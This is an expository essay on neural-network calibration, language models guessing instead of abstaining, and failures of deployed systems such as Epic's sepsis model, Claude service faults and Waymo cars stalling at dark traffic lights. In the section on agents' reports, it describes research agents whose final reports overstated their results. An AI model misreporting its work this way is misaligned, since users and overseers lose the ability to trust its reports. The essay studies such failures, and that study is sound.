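The calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15, or 9 points. This network is overconfident in both bins, but its confidence is still useful, because discarding the 40 less confident answers raises accuracy from 76% to 90%. Confidence can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. If ten classes are equally common, a classifier that gives each class 10% for every image has no calibration error.

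Calibration also depends on the data. The imaginary model that told cows from camels by the background was perfectly calibrated on ordinary photographs. Swapping the backgrounds left its confidence at 95% but reduced its accuracy to 5%, a calibration error of 90 points.

### Overconfidence on familiar data

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) measured calibration error for 19 combinations of network and dataset. Most of the errors were between 4 and 10 points, and larger networks tended to have larger errors. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 categories, a small network of an older design had an error of 4.9 points, while a more accurate network with 110 layers had an error of 16.5.

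Their explanation is that training rewards confidence as well as correct answers. Once a large network gets nearly every training image right, it can still reduce its training loss by raising the probabilities it gives the correct answers from, say, 99% to 99.9%. It is right less often on new images, but its confidence stays high. During one training run, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities became less accurate.

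Temperature scaling is a simple correction that works well on familiar data. It divides all the scores by a constant *T*, which the developer chooses using images kept out of training. A *T* above 1 lowers the confidence without changing any answers. Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5 points to 1.3. All these networks date from 2017 or earlier, so the size of their errors before correction may not be typical of later designs.

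### Near certainty about meaningless images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that mean nothing to people but a network classifies with high confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to images and keeps those to which the network gives the highest confidence. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, the median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 rounds, though the images looked nothing like digits.

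AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, was harder to fool. When the algorithm changed pixels independently, which produces something like television static, the median confidence was only 22% after 20,000 rounds, though confidence exceeded 99% for 45 categories. An algorithm that produced regular patterns raised the median to 88% after 5,000 rounds. Some of these patterns shared features with the object AlexNet identified. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and his co-authors also retrained the digit reader to put such images in a separate class, but new searches kept finding images that fooled it.

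These are worst-case results, because the algorithm selected for confidence. Results are milder for noise that nobody has selected. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, tested ordinary networks on blurred random noise. A digit reader's average confidence fell from 99% on real digits to 46% on noise. The average for a network trained on CIFAR-10 fell only from 95% on real photographs to 82% on noise, which is far too small a drop.

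### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein and his co-authors also proved that many networks make predictions with higher confidence as an input moves away from their training data. The proof covers ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear with a finite number of linear regions because they use rectified linear units.

Take any input *x* and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor α. The input then moves outward in a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line that has left one never re-enters it, so the line crosses only a finite number of borders. Beyond the last border it stays in a single region forever, and there the score for class *k* is

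*z*ₖ(α*x*) = α(*v*ₖ·*x*) + *a*ₖ,

where the slopes *v*ₖ and the constant *a*ₖ no longer change. The gap between the scores of two classes is α(*v*₁ − *v*₂)·*x* + (*a*₁ − *a*₂), which grows steadily with α.

With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between their scores. If the constants are equal and the gap is 1, the confidence is 73%. For an input ten times as far out, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%, although the input resembles the training data less. With more classes, the gap between the highest score and each of the others grows in the same way. The only exceptions are directions where the top two classes tie exactly and regions where two classes have identical slopes, which Hein and his co-authors think rarely occur in a normally trained network.

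Temperature scaling can't prevent this because it only divides the gap by a constant. With *T* = 5, the input has to be moved five times as far to reach the same confidence. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because the confidence on these inputs eventually exceeds any threshold.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. To see whether it still matters, the experimenters multiplied noise images by a growing factor until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor ranged from 1.5 to 28 across four ordinary networks. After the experimenters clipped the pixel values to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still received a confidence above 95%.

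Some learned classifiers do become less confident far from their training data. A radial basis function network scores an input by its closeness to stored examples. When the input is far from all of them, every score approaches zero, and each of *K* classes gets a probability of about 1/*K*. Waltz had credited associative memories with a similar ability to detect unfamiliar events. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a specially designed class to a ReLU network also prevents this overconfidence, because the added class eventually outweighs the others as inputs move farther away. But such guarantees concern inputs very far from the data, and most of the unfamiliar inputs that users supply are much closer.

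### Calibration as the data shift

The best evidence on these closer inputs comes from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, making 80 distorted versions of each test set. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion increased, whichever method they used to estimate confidence. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points. A quarter of the distorted test sets had an error at or above the upper quartile.

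| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Average of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling helps least on degraded images, where users most need it, because the developer chose *T* to suit clean ones. Averaging the probabilities of several networks worked better. If networks with different random starting weights give different predictions for a strange image, the confidence of their averaged prediction drops. Five networks gave most of the benefit but took five times as much computation to run as one. A single network with twice as many filters in each layer didn't improve in the same way, so the benefit doesn't come simply from having more weights.

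Averaging networks does not always help. On advertisement-click data shifted by replacing categories at random, the median calibration error was 9.7 points for an ordinary network, 10.0 for the average of ten networks and 11.3 after temperature scaling. Averaging also depends on the networks making different mistakes. Goodfellow's twelve networks mostly failed together on altered digits, so their average could not give much warning of failure.

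### Refusing the doubtful cases

Many users need calibration less than they need a way to set aside the answers most likely to be wrong. A hospital could send the least confident tenth of a network's diagnoses to a doctor, even if its confidence scores were all too high. This works if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones, as they often do on data similar to the training data.

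A network's confidence is a less reliable warning of error when some inputs belong to none of the classes it learned. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then added sequences from 60 other classes to the test. Averaging several networks worked best, but fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right. The networks could choose only from the ten classes they had learned, so every answer about the other 60 had to be wrong. They could signal these errors only through low confidence.

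Hein and his co-authors tried to train for this. Half the images in their training were noise, altered at each step to find the version that received the highest confidence, and the training pushed that confidence down. They then set a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and counted how many other images also got through:

| Images that the network should reject | Accepted after ordinary training | Accepted after training on noise |
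|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82% | 0% |
| House numbers | 78% | 12% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 72% | 71% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 67% | 68% |
| CIFAR-10 images altered by an attacker | 100% | 59% |

The training did not reduce accuracy on normal images. It also generalised to house numbers, which look nothing like noise, but did not help with other photographs. Like the networks themselves, detection of unfamiliar inputs thus seems to work for some kinds of strangeness and fail for others that a person would find equally obvious. *Trust Issues* (2020) found that uncertainty estimates did not reliably detect unfamiliar cases in tabular medical data either.

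An attacker can alter images so that a network is more confident about them than about unaltered ones. For a randomly chosen pair of CIFAR-10 images, one altered and one not, the ordinary network was more confident about the altered one about 97% of the time. Rejecting its least confident answers would therefore mostly discard good ones.

Most hand-written programs, however, report no degree of confidence, so even a poorly calibrated probability is more informative. More than half of the random changes to bubble sort produced a wrong result without a crash, and the output gave no indication of how far to trust it. An explicit check, where a program has one, is usually better than a confidence threshold. MYCIN could reject the name of a bacterium that was not in its vocabulary, with no threshold to choose. But such checks cover only the conditions that somebody thought to test for.

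### Why language models guess

Language models also compute probabilities, but users normally see only the text, so any warning has to appear there, in a sentence such as "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that plausible false statements originate in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them in the text. On this argument, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that the model is roughly calibrated, which this kind of training encourages. A model could avoid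 every error by saying that it doesn't know, but it would then no longer imitate the text well.

Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but the tests that developers compete on discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing never has a lower expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

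They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

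The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from the scoring. Kalai and colleagues point to one suggestive case, GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after the first stage of training and less so after the later stage. On the medical questions without their pictures, GPT-4o got by far the lowest score of the five models because it often refused to answer, which illustrates the incentive to guess.

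### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some rest on a false premise, and others lack essential information. For example, a question about how much of a drug to give a dog leaves out the dog's weight, which the dose depends on. The main measure was the share of these questions on which the model expressed doubt, asked for details or declined to answer.

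The models abstained nearly every time on questions whose answers nobody knows, but almost never on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less often on average than the versions without that training, even on mathematics and science. These two models often invented the information that a question left out. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on questions it could answer, but no better, and sometimes worse, at abstaining on the rest.

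This gives some support to the argument about incentives. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one model after each stage of its training, and it abstained less after the stage that rewarded only answers that a program could verify as correct. The models' reasoning often expressed uncertainty that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but do not report the difference to the user. If so, the model has a warning signal that is missing only from its answer, which should be easier to repair than having no signal at all. Instructing the models to watch for unanswerable questions made them abstain more often, without many needless refusals.

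The models in that test, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old. More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the company Artificial Analysis. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and gives the share on which it offered a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. A blog post, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), quotes these rates from June 2026:

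| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28% |

In November, Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported a far lower rate of 4.2% for a still-unreleased Google model. It was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so the model did not achieve it by refusing nearly everything. The benchmark's version had changed since June, which makes the comparison inexact, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. If a model knows the answers to half the questions, nearly half of the answers it gives are wrong at a rate of 86%, compared with only about one in 25 at a rate of 4.2%.

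Such a wide range among capable models suggests that guessing depends heavily on training and isn't inevitable in neural networks. However, the test covers only factual recall. A model that declines to give a date it can't recall may still fail to detect that a question leaves out the dog's weight.

### Agents' reports on their own work

When an agent works for hours or days, the user often relies on its final report to find out whether it succeeded. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that compared such reports with results. The agents had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. Despite experiments costing thousands of dollars, they achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain, and their reports overstated what they had done.

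In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked for six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' human authors rejected both results. The agents repeatedly showed poor judgment about what counts as publishable research, which could lead an agent to overstate its results without intending to deceive.

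Both experiments cover very few tasks, so they don't show how often agents' reports mislead. They do suggest two reasons the problem is hard to avoid. Agents cope well with tools that return error messages, but disappointing research results don't trigger one, and the agent that did the work also judges it. Epoch could recognise the exaggeration because it already knew how much the human method had gained, but somebody who asks an agent for a new discovery has no such figure for comparison.

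## What records from deployed systems show

Unlike experimental results, records from deployed systems depend on which failures people notice, as well as on how the systems fail. Some of the most useful records come from medicine, because hospitals eventually learn what was wrong with most patients and can compare that with a model's predictions.

### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, offers a model that recalculates each inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score reaches a threshold. The model is a form of logistic regression, not a neural network, but it also learns from examples.

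*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing and the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 cases of sepsis, or 67%. These counts imply that sepsis occurred in 12% of stays with an alert and 5% of those without one. In only 183 of the stays with an alert, about one in 38, did the patient have sepsis and receive antibiotics late. Those are the cases where a warning could have helped most.

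The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to the way Epic defined sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objects that hospitals bill inconsistently and that clinicians miss cases. His team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after a clinician had acted, when an alert can count as correct but still be useless. He adds that Epic's analysis used a different definition but wasn't wrong.

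Hospitals had been installing the model since 2017, about four years before these results appeared. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that the model did not need approval from the US drug and device regulator, that no formal system tracked its performance across hospitals, and that nobody had to report cases where it worsened a patient's care. A doctor who treated a patient with sepsis and saw no alert had little reason to suspect a general problem, since nobody expected the model to catch every case.

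The accuracy of Epic's sepsis model varies widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The second version is much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 over 227,091 stays in four health systems, although results still differed between institutions and only a small share of the alerts were correct.

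### Too many alerts

The first version failed more obviously in 2020. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of these researchers chaired the committee that decided to switch off the alerts.

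Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker, so even a perfect model would have flagged a larger share of them. The model became more disruptive, but the researchers did not measure whether its alerts were correct, so their figures don't show whether it became less accurate.

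The hospital reacted to the extra alerts within a month, but the model's missed cases took years to discover because, unlike false alarms, they didn't interrupt nurses. Staff complaints are therefore a poor way to learn about a model's silent failures, even when staff report false alarms promptly.

### How often hospitals check

Most changes that disrupt a clinical model are less dramatic than a pandemic. Finlayson et al. list new laboratory tests, new diagnostic codes, mergers with rural clinics, and routine software updates that change what a variable means. After such an update, the model still produces scores in the usual form.

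In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four anonymous clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organisation after their release. None performed as well as it had in testing. Calibration worsened in all four, often before the models became worse at ranking patients by risk. This order is plausible because a model that doubles its risk estimate for every patient still ranks them in the same order. The decline was more closely associated with missing or late data than with changes in the patients. Hospitals can measure missing data immediately but may wait weeks to learn whether a prediction was right. The sample is small, but Kopanitsa's suggestion to monitor inputs as well as outcomes seems sound.

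Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 70% of US hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks by 2025. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* and found that, in 2024, 58.1% of hospitals with such models monitored them after release. This figure probably counts only hospitals that monitored all or most of their models. From 2023 to 2024, the share that checked accuracy for all or most models rose from 62.6% to 70.7%, and the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8%.

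The survey relied on hospitals' own answers and didn't test how good their monitoring was. Interviews in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* suggest that it was often basic. Most institutions used ad hoc methods. One informatics specialist said that about five years earlier nobody had monitored anything, and that the specialist's own centre had begun by deciding to check each model at least once a year. A yearly check could easily have missed the whole first wave of the pandemic.

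### Six faults in Claude

A language model's answers are harder to check than a diagnosis, because often no later event proves them right or wrong. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of periods when its Claude models gave worse answers than they should have. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers August and September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026, mainly concerning Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software.

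| Change | Effect | In place |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September 2025 |
| Wrong setting on some servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code | 25 August to 2 September 2025 |
| New code exposed a compiler bug | The most probable next token sometimes dropped out | Late August to 4 September 2025, or 12 September for one model |
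| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April 2026 |
| Old reasoning deleted at every turn instead of once | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | 26 March to 10 April 2026 |
| Instruction to write very briefly | A 3% drop on one test | 16 to 20 April 2026 |

Anthropic deliberately cut the reasoning effort to make the tool faster, and told users about it. The other five changes had unintended effects. None of the six altered the models' weights. The faults were in the code, settings and instructions that people had written around the networks, but to users the model seemed to have become less capable.

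The 2025 account gives several reasons why diagnosis took weeks. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The company's tests also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

The routing fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, too few to change average accuracy much. If it lowered accuracy on those requests from 80% to 60%, overall accuracy would have fallen by 0.16 percentage points. A test would need about 250,000 questions for a drop of that size to be twice the standard error. On 29 August the company made a routine change to how it distributed traffic, which raised the share of affected requests to 16% two days later. On the same assumption, accuracy would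 then have fallen by 3.2 points, which a test with 1,000 questions would probably detect.

Such a test would also have had to run on the affected servers. Individual users could see the fault more easily than the average suggests, because once a request went to the wrong server, the rest of the conversation usually went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Complaints rose on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the traffic change. In its status report, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs.

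Anthropic responded by building more sensitive tests and promising to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. In 2026 it could quickly confirm that those systems were working properly, but the new faults were in the product built on top of them. The change that deleted old reasoning passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made the fault hard to reproduce inside the company. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic again credits users with revealing the problems.

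The deletion of Claude's reasoning was a particularly clear silent failure. Claude would "continue executing, but increasingly without memory of why" it had chosen its actions. A conventional program might well have crashed after losing data it needed, but Claude kept working from what remained in the conversation.

### How tolerance hides faults

Anthropic's experience suggests that a single model can mask faults in the software around it, much as Waltz feared networks would mask one another's defects.

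The better a coding agent is at repairing its mistakes, the harder it is to judge its condition from the number of tasks it fails. Suppose an agent makes 40 slips in every 1,000 tasks and repairs nine out of ten of them, so that four tasks fail. A new fault then doubles the slips to 80, and eight tasks fail. In a test of 1,000 tasks, someone could easily mistake the rise from four failures to eight for chance, but chance would hardly ever produce a rise from 40 slips to 80.

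Hand-written code can hide faults too. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a bug that sometimes dropped a token. They removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but it had also been hiding a deeper compiler bug. That bug then came and went depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

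Tolerance is still desirable, because users whose agent repaired its slips got working software that they would otherwise not have had. But developers need to count the repairs. Server memory that corrects flipped bits usually counts the corrections, so that an operator can replace a failing chip before it loses data. Developers could similarly track how often an agent retries a step or reverses an edit. For clinical models, the missing and late inputs that Kopanitsa describes provide a comparable warning.

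Fault tolerance is more dangerous when a system hides the effects of a fault without repairing them. A fluent answer looks much the same whether the reasoning behind it is complete or has been lost. Users eventually noticed that Claude was repeating itself, but someone who saw only one answer would have seen little sign of the fault.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

A car that stops in the road, by contrast, is hard to overlook. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, where Waymo ran hundreds of driverless taxis. Fortune (2025) describes videos in which some of the cars stopped with their hazard lights on at traffic lights that had lost power. Others stopped in the middle of an intersection, and drivers had to swerve around them.

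Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. But a car sometimes also requests confirmation before crossing, a precaution that Waymo introduced early in its deployment and that had worked well in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested. Waymo suspended the service, directed the cars to pull over, and began changing the software so that cars with information about a power cut would cross more decisively.

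Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that mobile phone networks also failed, and warns that cars could lose contact with remote staff. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog, so it may be incomplete.

A backlog can turn a modest overload into a severe delay. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute. At 90 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. At 120, the queue grows by 20 every minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait six minutes. If Waymo's account is right, this brittleness came from a cautious rule and limited staff, and had little to do with the cars' ability to recognise a dark traffic light.

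The stopped cars also show a limit of fail-stop design. A car that halts in an intersection is an obstacle, so a designer has to specify where a machine should stop as well as when. Stopping at the kerb, as Waymo later had its cars do, is much closer to the ideal.

A system can also fail by continuing to operate while making mistakes. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society lists other recent incidents in which Waymo's cars failed to stop for school buses, killed two pets, and drove with an undetected stowaway in the boot. A car that fails to stop for a school bus may still give its passenger a smooth ride, so the company may learn of the error only if a bystander or a camera records it.

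Reducing one kind of failure can increase the other. If cars request confirmation less often, fewer will block the road, but more may cross when they should have waited. Stalled cars attract far more attention than unsafe crossings that happen to end well, so public pressure could push a company towards too little caution.

### When every copy fails at once

Waymo's cars stalled together because they followed the same rule on the same evening. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of getting stuck on any given day. If the causes are independent, about ten cars get stuck each day, and almost never more than 25. If all the cars share a single cause, none gets stuck on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 do on the remaining day. Both cases average ten a day, so a failure rate per car or per mile doesn't distinguish them. But a city can easily tow ten cars, while a thousand stuck at once could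 block its emergency services.

Human drivers sometimes fail together too, as when the dark traffic lights caused gridlock among them. But they differ in experience and judgment, and they don't all need permission from the same office.

Copies of a model fail together only if they operate under similar conditions. When COVID-19 arrived, alerts from Epic's model increased at most of the larger hospitals, but the change varied more at smaller ones. In ordinary times, the model was useful at some hospitals and close to guessing at others. A good result at one hospital is therefore weak evidence that an identical copy will work at another, though a single event can disrupt many copies at once.

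Identical software is easier to repair. Waymo, for example, can correct its whole fleet with one update. An update can also spread a new fault just as widely, as CrowdStrike's did. After its 2026 faults, Anthropic adopted gradual releases for some changes.

### What never reaches the record

These cases are a biased sample of failures. Both accounts of Claude's faults come from one company that chose to publish them. A company that published nothing would have fewer recorded failures, whatever the quality of its models. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, is also biased towards events that journalists find interesting.

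The number of uneventful uses is also seldom known. Driverless cars are a partial exception, because Waymo tracks the miles its cars travel without a driver and has passed 200 million. But mileage is the wrong measure of how the cars handle power cuts. Waymo reported how many dark traffic lights its cars crossed, but not how many cars got stuck or for how long, and Fortune could not establish how many were on the road. Anthropic's 16% figure is similarly incomplete, because it counts misrouted requests rather than bad answers.

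Deployed products also mix learned and hand-written parts, which makes it hard to use these cases to compare the two. Hand-written software or instructions caused the faults in Claude, and a cautious rule apparently caused the taxis to stall. The sepsis alerts during the pandemic are the clearest example of new conditions disrupting a learned model, but nobody measured the model's accuracy at the 24 hospitals. These records best show how a learned component affects the chance that people notice a fault, wherever the fault began.

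Silent failures are the most undercounted. If a system has 100 obvious failures and 900 silent ones, and people report 90% of the obvious failures but only 5% of the silent ones, the record will contain 90 obvious failures and 45 silent ones. Obvious failures will then make up two thirds of the record but only a tenth of all failures.

More reports of the same kind would not correct this. Someone has to check cases that nobody complained about, as the Michigan researchers did when they compared the sepsis scores with the outcome of every eligible stay. A random sample is often enough. If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, provided the reviewer would have recognised an error.
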